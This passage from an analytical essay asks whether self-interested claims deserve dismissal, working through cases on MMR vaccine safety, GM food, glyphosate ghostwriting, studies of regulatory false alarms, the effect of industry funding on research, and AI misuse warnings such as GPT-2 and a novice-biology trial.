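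A harsher objection from opponents of vaccination is that in 2011 American prosecutors charged one of the 2002 paper's authors, Poul Thorsen, with stealing research money from the CDC. Theft would be a good reason to distrust him, but he had no part in the 2019 study, which reached the same result with different children. Japan stopped using MMR in 1993 because of the meningitis, and in Yokohama autism diagnoses kept rising among children born too late to receive the vaccine.

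The case for vaccine safety therefore holds up without the manufacturers, but the warning is much weaker without Wakefield. *Vaccine Hesitancy* notes that nobody has ever replicated his findings, so the only other evidence is reports from parents who noticed symptoms after an injection, and coincidence would produce many such reports anyway.

### What exposed Wakefield

Wakefield also had a motive. *How to Improve Research Funding in Academia?* reports that lawyers for families who blamed vaccines paid him about $670,000 and that he held a patent on a new vaccine. A successful lawsuit would have helped the lawyers, and a loss of confidence in MMR would have created demand for an alternative.

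The public did not learn this until February 2004, when the journalist Brian Deer reported in the *Sunday Times* that a lawyer suing the manufacturers had funded Wakefield, and that the paper had concealed how carefully the children in it had been chosen. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, neither the journal nor Wakefield's co-authors had known about the money. Ten of the 13 authors withdrew the claim about MMR that year. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council ruled against Wakefield, who then lost his licence to practise.

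The claim therefore failed because other studies could not replicate it, while an investigation of Wakefield's finances and patients exposed his misconduct. The first large Danish study appeared 15 months before Deer's report. Anyone who had read it already had a strong reason to reject the warning, whether or not Wakefield had been paid.

The investigation still produced evidence that epidemiology could not. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* reports that three of the 12 children had never been diagnosed with autism. *Vaccine Hesitancy* adds that Wakefield knew his own laboratory had refuted his central theory about the measles virus. How he found patients also matters. If he picked families because they blamed the vaccine, he would have found eight sets of parents blaming it whether or not it was harmful, so their reports have a likelihood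 ratio of about 1.

Judging by visible motives in 1998 would have led people to the wrong side. People knew about the manufacturers' profits and the doctors' bonuses, while Wakefield looked like a hospital doctor risking his career to help parents. His letter to *The Lancet* that May came closest to hinting at another motive, when he mentioned agreeing to assess a few children for a legal-aid case. The timing test would have failed too, because he already suspected by 1995, before the lawyers hired him, that the measles vaccine caused bowel disease, although he made the claim about autism afterwards.

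Deer's report may have changed more minds than the Danish data did. Vaccination rates in England stopped falling in 2003–04 and then slowly recovered, which fits the date of his article, though doctors had been trying to reassure parents for years. Some people were unaware of both the study and the scandal. *Giving Bad Science the Stamp of Approval* describes an Italian court that upheld a family's claim in 2012 after the court's own expert cited Wakefield's paper, which had been retracted two years earlier. An appeal court overturned the judgment.

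### The American government takes up the claim

In the United States, the claim returned as government policy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer and long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. That November the CDC, which he oversees, changed its website to suggest that vaccines might cause autism, as Techdirt's sharply critical *Clown Show* (2025) reported.

On 10 August 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer vaccines for children. The order does not directly mention autism, but he publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in diagnoses. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) found that Kennedy's research project had cost millions of dollars and missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link. The White House did not tell Seitz and Armour what research the president was relying on.

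The order also called for splitting MMR into separate vaccines, as Wakefield had in 1998. Kennedy said that a study that "just came out" very strongly supported this, but McDonald (2026), in *RFK Jr. Falsely Claims New Evidence Supports Splitting MMR Vaccine*, found no credible study, recent or old, that did. Splitting the vaccine would mean more injections and a longer wait before children were protected against all three diseases. The Danish results are evidence that the combined vaccine is not dangerous, which weakens the case for splitting it.

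Kennedy's critics can point to a financial motive. Before he took office, he had an agreement to receive a share of the fees from clients he referred to a law firm that was suing the vaccine maker Merck over a product other than MMR. That is a reason to ask him for the study, but it isn't evidence that MMR is safe, just as Merck's profits aren't evidence that it is harmful.

### Genetically modified food

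Plant scientists make a genetically modified crop by inserting or altering genes directly instead of relying on crossbreeding. The two most common changes let a crop produce Bt, a bacterial toxin that kills insects, or survive weedkiller. American farmers began growing such crops on a large scale in 1996, and the chemical company Monsanto sold much of the seed.

Opponents of genetically modified crops accused Monsanto and scientists beholden to it of vouching for the company's own products. The accusation had some basis. In 2015 the *New York Times* published emails showing that Monsanto had given the University of Florida $25,000 for the public outreach of a plant scientist who defended the crops.

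The US National Academies published the most thorough review in 2016. Its committee examined about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from the modified crops then on sale was riskier to eat than food from conventional crops. The committee also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten modified food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions that suggested the crops were causing harm.

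Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, reported that six of the 20 reviewers had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. Schwab had an interest too, since he worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against modified crops, but the charge is about public records and does not depend on his word. The Academies should have disclosed the ties. A reader who distrusted those six members could still check the comparison between continents, because no seed company controls Europe's cancer registries. It is a crude comparison, since Americans and Europeans differ in many other ways, and it would miss a small or rare effect.

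A 2011 study of 94 articles on the health and nutritional effects of genetically modified crops found that those with an author employed by the industry were more likely to reach favourable conclusions, although industry funding alone made no clear difference. *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud et al., 2016) examined 672 articles on how well Bt crops kill insects and how long they keep doing so. About 40% of the articles had a conflict of interest, and these reported favourable results 50% more often than the rest.

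The association is real but much smaller than the sevenfold difference among reviews of passive smoking, and part of it may reflect which crops the companies chose to test. Guillemaud and colleagues studied how well the crops killed insects, not how they affected human health, so their result is a reason to discount company trials but isn't evidence about food safety.

For food safety itself, the removal test leaves plenty of evidence. According to *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects*, at least 406 of 698 reports (58%) had no financial or professional conflict of interest. The count comes from Miguel Sánchez of ChileBio, which is funded by companies that develop modified crops. Even if he had wrongly classified half of the 406 as free of conflicts, about 200 would remain.

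Sánchez and his co-author also looked at 35 studies that opponents often cite as evidence of harm. They could confirm that 14 (40%) were free of conflicts, and they identified a conflict in four. The other 17 did not name their funders, so the share without a conflict could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. That range includes the earlier figure of 58%, so it is too wide to show that either side has fewer conflicts.

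Some of the warnings did have interested backers. The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported in 2012 that rats fed one of Monsanto's modified maize varieties developed more tumours. His group's studies received support from an organisation whose funder had publicly backed campaigns against modified crops. But the stronger objection was to the experiment, which used only ten rats of each sex per group and a strain that often develops tumours anyway. A later two-year study, funded by the European Union, tested the same maize on larger groups of rats and found no harm.

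In 1996 a careful observer had little evidence beyond the companies' own tests and could reasonably have wanted independent ones. By 2016 there were independent tests and twenty years of experience with the crops. Judged by that evidence, the companies were right that the crops were safe to eat, though each new crop needs its own tests because a different gene could have a different effect.

### Monsanto's hidden authors

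The safety of genetically modified food and the safety of glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup, are separate questions, though people often treat them as one because many modified crops can survive glyphosate. Maize that tolerates glyphosate could be safe to eat even if the spray gave farmworkers cancer, and farmers also use glyphosate on fields with no modified crops. Monsanto's conduct over glyphosate was considerably worse than anything known about its food-safety research.

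In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that found Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee proposed that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee said Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

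The journal did retract the review. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the notice appeared online that November, by which time other papers had cited it 614 times. Two academics, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, had asked for the retraction in July. The editor, Martin van den Berg, objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review without being named as authors, and that its conclusions about cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies although other studies existed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists.

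Van den Berg did not show that the review's conclusion was false. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls for the retraction to be reversed and argues that nobody has identified a scientific flaw serious enough to justify it. This argument defends the review's conclusion better than it defends the review itself. Readers of a review have to trust its authors' choice of evidence, so they need to know who chose it.

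The dispute has since widened. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) covers papers from 2013 and 2015 that the EPA has cited. Authors on both papers stand by them, and one of the 2015 authors was a Monsanto employee, listed as such in the paper. Bayer called the allegations an attempt by "the litigation industry" to discredit sound science for profit. Jason MacLean, one of the three academics behind the complaint, has been an expert witness for people suing the company. But the emails are Monsanto's own, so his fees cannot explain their contents.

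### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

The ghostwriting of the 2000 review is a reason to give it no weight and to judge glyphosate's safety on the other evidence. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer. They disagree partly because the international agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA assesses whether it is likely to at the doses people receive.

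The best evidence independent of Monsanto comes from the Agricultural Health Study, a US government project. It followed about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides, most of whom had used glyphosate. In 2018 its researchers reported no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the blood cancer at the centre of the lawsuits. They found more cases of a rarer blood cancer, acute myeloid leukaemia, among the heaviest glyphosate users, but too few to rule out chance.

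In November 2026 scientists at the NIEHS, the federal institute for environmental health, released new reviews of the animal and human studies. Kennedy's department had requested the reviews in late 2025. Kennedy had earlier helped represent a man who sued Monsanto over Roundup, so both he and Bayer had an interest in the outcome. The scientists concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and not all studies had found them. They had planned to formally rate the strength of the evidence, but NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that they dropped this step when they decided to write journal articles instead.

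Each side read these reviews as support for its own view. In its press release *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, presented them as a sharp break with the EPA. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026), the blogger Health Nerd pointed out that the reviews contained no new data and that the two human studies the reviewers rated highest showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Those points are well supported, but he is a little more confident than the reviewers, who reported a positive association with blood cancers overall and could not rule out chance.

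The courts have not settled whether the weed killer causes cancer either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue Monsanto under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the EPA's approval of a label without the warning. That reasoning concerns who decides what labels say. On 5 December PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

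The danger therefore counts as unresolved, and the studies of heavy users suggest that any added risk of lymphoma is small. Readers in 2000 could not have known who wrote the Williams review, but they could have seen Monsanto's scientists in the acknowledgements and the company's unpublished studies in the references, and discounted the review for both reasons. After 2017, readers could know who wrote it. The EPA says its next assessment will not rely on the retracted review, according to The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the agency expects to finish the assessment early in 2027.

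## Adding up the cases

Ten claims from the disputes over technologies from tobacco to genetically modified food are settled enough to score. Each served the person or company that made it, so a listener could have dismissed any of them because of the claimant's motive. The table compares three rules the listener might have followed: believing the opposite of the claim, believing every warning of danger regardless of its source, and applying the removal test to the evidence available in the year shown.

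| Claim and year | Was the danger real? | Reversal | Believe every danger | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies: cigarettes are not harmful (1954) | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Lead industry: leaded gasoline is safe (1950) | Yes | Right | Right | No answer |
| Climate scientists: warming is dangerous (2006) | Yes | Wrong | Right | No answer |
| DuPont: it is too early to restrict CFCs (1980) | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
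| DuPont: CFCs should go (1988) | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Consultants: computers will mishandle dates (1997) | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Consultants: society will break down (1999) | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Vaccine makers: MMR does not cause autism (1998) | No | Wrong | Wrong | No answer |
| Seed companies: modified food is safe to eat (1996) | No | Wrong | Wrong | No answer |
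| Wakefield: MMR may cause autism (1998) | No | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| **Total right** | | **5 of 10** | **6 of 10** | **5, with 5 unanswered** |

Reversal was right in five of the ten cases, no better than tossing a coin. Believing every claimed danger did slightly better, but only because six of the ten dangers were real. That rule's score always equals the share of real dangers in the list, so it depends on which cases are chosen.

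Reversal also produces contradictions. A listener who reversed DuPont's statements would have concluded in 1980 that CFCs destroy ozone and in 1988 that they do not. The MMR vaccine's makers profited if people thought it safe, and Wakefield profited if they thought it dangerous, so the listener would have had to believe it was both dangerous and safe. When interested parties take opposite sides of a question, reversal gets one right and one wrong whatever the facts are. Four of the ten rows come from such pairs. A listener who gave the speaker's word no weight would have avoided all five of reversal's mistakes, but would have needed other evidence to reach any conclusion.

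The removal test gave no wrong answers, but in half the cases it gave no answer. In 1950 hardly anyone outside the lead industry had studied how exhaust affected the public. In 1996 the seed companies had done most of the tests on their crops, and in early 1998 nobody had done a large study of MMR and autism. The climate row depends on how strictly a scorer applies the test. Lindzen accused everyone who lives on research grants, and removing them all leaves almost no published climate science in 2006. But a scorer who kept the papers that Exxon's scientists had published, often with academic co-authors, would mark that row as right.

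The removal test's lack of wrong answers is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because a scorer decides whether a danger was real using the same sources the test keeps, those independent of both sides. Given enough time, the scorer and the test will nearly always agree. By the end of 2002, for example, the first Danish study had provided the answer for both MMR rows. The test can be wrong only if the early independent evidence is misleading, as it was in the American swine flu scare of 1976.

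### How much the coding matters

Several of these verdicts are open to dispute, and changing them changes the totals.

| Change | Reversal | Believe every danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Leave out modified food as unresolved | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Leave out Wakefield, whose motive was secret in 1998 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Leave out the breakdown of society, because nobody tested what would have happened without repairs | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
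| Leave out DuPont's support for ending CFCs, as a statement against interest | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Count the date fault as too minor to be a danger | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Add Harold Brown's warning about alternating current | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on the year 2000 date fault was wasted. Someone persuaded by this could reasonably count that case differently, and reversal would then come out ahead. The case for leaving out Wakefield is stronger, since only the vaccine makers' motive was visible in 1998.

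Five of the ten claims were right. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. These claims were not chosen at random, and they are not independent. Two are about MMR, two are about the year 2000, and DuPont was involved in three.

A bigger problem is that these disputes are famous. Suppose people dismissed 1,000 claims because of the claimants' motives and were right about 900 of them. If historians write about one in ten of the mistakes but only one in a hundred of the correct dismissals, readers will find ten mistakes and nine correct dismissals. They would conclude that dismissal works 47% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Historians could just as easily favor the correct dismissals, and then the readers' estimate would be too high.

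Bayesian Investor (2018), a professional stock picker's blog, raises a similar problem in a review of a book about people who gave accurate warnings, including one who had predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. The blogger points out that thousands of similarly competent people are warning that something is wrong with one company or another, some of them to attract attention or manipulate markets, and says he ignores most of them. Readers can't learn how often such warnings are right from a book about people whose warnings were accurate.

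### Mazur's 31 warnings

Letting somebody else choose the cases can reduce this bias. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 health warnings from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. They included warnings about fluoridated water, nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur judged 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. A rule of believing every danger would have been right 58% of the time, close to its score in the table. The agreement may mean little, since Lawless, too, listed disputes that had become well known.

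Mazur's more useful results concern how to tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when a government agent or a citizens' group raised them. They were also more often true when they appeared in isolation than amid news of other health threats. Unusual efforts to get publicity made no difference, so distrusting a warning because its backers promoted it hard would not have helped. Rachel Carson's warning about the insecticide DDT is one exception to these patterns. She was a writer, not a research scientist, and her readers had recently heard a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide.

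### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner started with 88 warnings that critics had already called false, which they found by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in 2013, with a list of how they had classified each case.

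They counted a case as a false positive if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that it was absent. A warning label counted as action, but a decision to study the question further did not.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Fluoridated water |
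| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power, where they overlooked radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of these cases are also in the table of ten claims. Hansen and Tickner classify ozone loss and global warming as real risks, MMR as an alarm that led to no regulation, and genetically modified organisms as unresolved. They left modified organisms unresolved partly because they wrote before the National Academies' 2016 review of modified crops.

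The four false positives have little in common. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not operate in humans. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They were slow to approve other uses even as reviews found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

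The other false positive, swine flu, is a good test of the three rules because critics raised the question of profit at the time. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. President Gerald Ford consulted the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Two congressmen, Henry Waxman and Andrew Maguire, suggested the programme might be a "rip-off" that would give vaccine makers huge profits.

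The epidemic never came. Vaccination can't explain this, because only 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine and the strain did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The government stopped the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

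Reversal would have been right about swine flu, and the removal test would have been wrong. Setting aside the vaccine makers still leaves the government's own experts, who supported the warning with good reason. As far as they knew, no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. There was some contrary evidence, since British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. If swine flu were added to the ten claims, reversal would be right on 6 of 11, the same as believing every claim of danger.

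### Cox's objection

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the idea of checking how often precaution goes wrong but objected to how Hansen's team had done it. He argued that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. In his view, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. They had also taken an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. With such criteria, Cox wrote, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might be why they found so few false alarms.

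Hansen's team published a response in the same journal. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that classifying the cases is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they are confident genuine false positives are rare.

Transparency lets other people correct a bias but doesn't remove it, and a large number of cases doesn't help if the same criterion distorts many of them. However, Cox's objection would not necessarily add to the four false positives. If a risk classed as real turns out to be uncertain, it moves to "the jury is still out", and it becomes a false positive only if there is good evidence of safety. Moving cases this way would still raise the proportion of false positives among those that remain. Hansen and Tickner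 classed 32 cases as either real risks or false positives, and four of them (13%) were false positives. If half of the 28 real risks were actually uncertain, the proportion would be 4 of 18, or 22%.

The 32 unresolved cases matter even more, because if all of them turned out to be harmless, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the count cannot establish with confidence how rare false alarms are. The list is also a sample of complaints about regulation, not of regulations or warnings, so 4 out of 88 does not measure how often either goes wrong.

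Each side of this argument also questioned the other's motives. A commentary by the Scientific Alliance, published by Cambridge Network, called the European Environment Agency, which published the 2013 chapter, "an organisation with a mission" and mentioned its director's links to an environmental group. Hansen and Tickner suggested that some industries complain of over-regulation as a strategy, which could explain why so many of the alleged false alarms were not false. Neither accusation helps to classify any of the cases. The Alliance made a better point when it wrote that "high confidence" was Hansen and Tickner's own subjective judgement. But it also said that they had put MMR among the unresolved cases, which their list shows is wrong.

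### How far money shifts conclusions

Neither Mazur's sample nor the 88 cases show how much to discount a claim by someone with a financial interest. Medical research provides a better measure, because many trials address similar questions and most report who funded them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The results are risk ratios, where 1 means industry sponsorship made no difference.

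| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80 of every 100 industry studies did. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their own results less often than those of independent studies, which is a reason to trust their data more than their summaries. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The harms result is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for people planning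 trials, still uses the 1.34 figure.

Cochrane found that industry studies were about as sound as others on most standard measures, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so careless methods do not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still choose a comparison that it is likely to win. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug, so those trials could not show that a competitor's drug was better.

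How much to discount an industry study depends on more than the ratio of 1.34. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 90% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. Independent trials then favour 60% of all drugs, and a favourable trial has a likelihood ratio of 3. Industry trials could favour 80%, about 1.34 times as many, in at least two ways.

If companies test the same mix of drugs as independent researchers but bias the trials, the trials might favour 95% of the drugs that work and 66% of those that don't. A favourable trial then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 and raises a listener's belief that the drug works from 50% to 59%. If companies instead run trials exactly as independent researchers do but test only promising drugs, of which 84% work, the likelihood ratio is still 3. The listener then has no reason to discount the trial and should start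 with a higher belief that the drug works. The truth probably lies between these two cases.

The size of the effect also varies a lot between fields. Guillemaud and colleagues' study of insect-killing crops found a difference of 50%, not much larger than the one for drugs. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 500 studies of how eating meat affects health. Of the industry-funded studies, 75% reached favourable conclusions, compared with 10% of the independently funded ones. That ratio of about seven is close to the one Barnes and Bero found among reviews of passive smoking. Some of the difference may reflect the choice of research question, because Teimouri and colleagues counted a finding of higher nutritional value as favourable, and a meat producer would rather fund research on nutrients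 than on cancer.

In other fields, researchers have found little or no effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that suited the funder in 178 trials of hand surgery. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports that industry involvement made almost no difference to the size of the reported benefits in cardiovascular trials, but 88% of those trials had industry funding, which left few others for comparison. A listener should therefore look for a figure from the relevant field before deciding how much to discount a company's research.

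### Where suspicion was right

The amount of money at stake did not separate the true claims from the false ones. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and its reassurances about them were wrong. Monsanto had much more at stake in modified crops, and its claim that they were safe to eat was correct.

Control of the data is a better guide than motive. The lead industry paid for every study of its additive for about 40 years. Tobacco lawyers chose research projects, and Philip Morris left unwelcome results unpublished. Wakefield's claim depended on 12 children, and he had concealed how they were selected. By contrast, climate critics could download the temperature readings, Chrysler could set its own clocks forward to test for Y2K failures, and Danish researchers could count autism diagnoses without going through a vaccine maker. But the seed companies also controlled most of the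 evidence in 1996, and their claim was true.

Drug trials provide only weak evidence that a company's control of the data predicts favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials analysed only by company staff and in 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference by funding was clearer, with favourable results in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those where industry shared the cost. A company's control of the data is therefore a poor basis for predicting what an independent study will find, though it is still a good reason to ask for one.

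A lack of independent support counts more heavily against a claim when somebody has looked for that support. By late 1999 a Senate committee and a United Nations body had both examined the year 2000 problem, and neither expected society to break down. That was good evidence against the consultants who predicted a breakdown. The lack of independent findings against leaded gasoline in 1950 was very weak evidence that it was safe.

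In several cases where suspicion proved correct, the claimants had also concealed their interests. Hayhurst did not tell the 1925 conference that Ethyl was paying him, and Wakefield did not disclose his ties to the lawyers. Tobacco companies set up research bodies that looked independent, first the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and then, in the 1980s, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes as a means of misleading the public about passive smoking. Such tactics are common. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications and identified eight corporate sectors that had repeatedly tried to influence science. They looked for cases of influence, though, so their review cannot show how often the companies' claims were false. Monsanto hid its part in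 writing the 2000 review of the weedkiller glyphosate, but whether glyphosate causes cancer is still unresolved.

When a field has enough studies, a reader can measure the effect of funding instead of guessing at it. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide to writing systematic reviews, recommends grouping studies by who paid for them and comparing the groups, which is a formal removal test. That comparison undermined the reassuring reviews of passive smoking but left the findings on e-cigarettes and quitting smoking intact.

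## AI warnings that events have already tested

Few questions about AI have been studied enough to compare results by funder. Still, several warnings that critics called marketing have been checked against outside tests, events and the companies' own later reports. The earliest was about a program that wrote paragraphs of text, and the latest is about the cryptography that protects the internet.

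### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model, which learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can write whole passages by doing this repeatedly. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam. It released a much smaller version and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision".

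François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) explained the reasoning behind the charge, which was that journalists cover research more if it sounds dangerous, and the coverage makes OpenAI's safety work look more valuable. The accusers had some evidence that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Next Web quotes the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researchers he knew of had.

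Some critics addressed the separate question of whether GPT-2 was dangerous. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, but did not claim to have the final answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later found that many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately hyping the model, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment.

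OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said that misuse of that month's version could change its plan to release the full model. MIT Technology Review reported that other researchers had by then replicated GPT-2, which some people thought made withholding it pointless.

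In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People surveyed by Cornell University researchers had rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

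OpenAI was checking its own warning, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. If it had only a 30% chance of noticing any misuse that occurred, someone who thought misuse was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to 41% after OpenAI found none. Withholding the model doesn't explain the lack of known misuse very well, since the August version was nearly as convincing as the one withheld and anyone could download it.

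OpenAI was therefore right that people could misuse GPT-2, but nothing on the scale it feared is known to have followed. Chollet's suspicion was a fair guide to that model but not to where the technology was heading, which OpenAI had also warned about. By July 2026, the security specialist Eric Rescorla considered existing models capable enough to be useful to attackers, including for producing misleading content (*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, 2026).

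### Biological help for novices

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than before, saying it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Google and OpenAI also treated biological misuse as a serious risk. That October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that suited it. He was responding to an essay about AI in general, but the accusation would also apply to the biological warning.

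Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no written procedures and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

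The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, not a significant difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which novices could not easily spot.

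So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they calculated, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the test had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of finding no significant difference was 64% if AI doubled the odds and 95% if it had no effect, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. A listener who was 50% sure that AI doubled the odds should therefore still be 40% sure. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28, and 50% confidence should fall to 22%.

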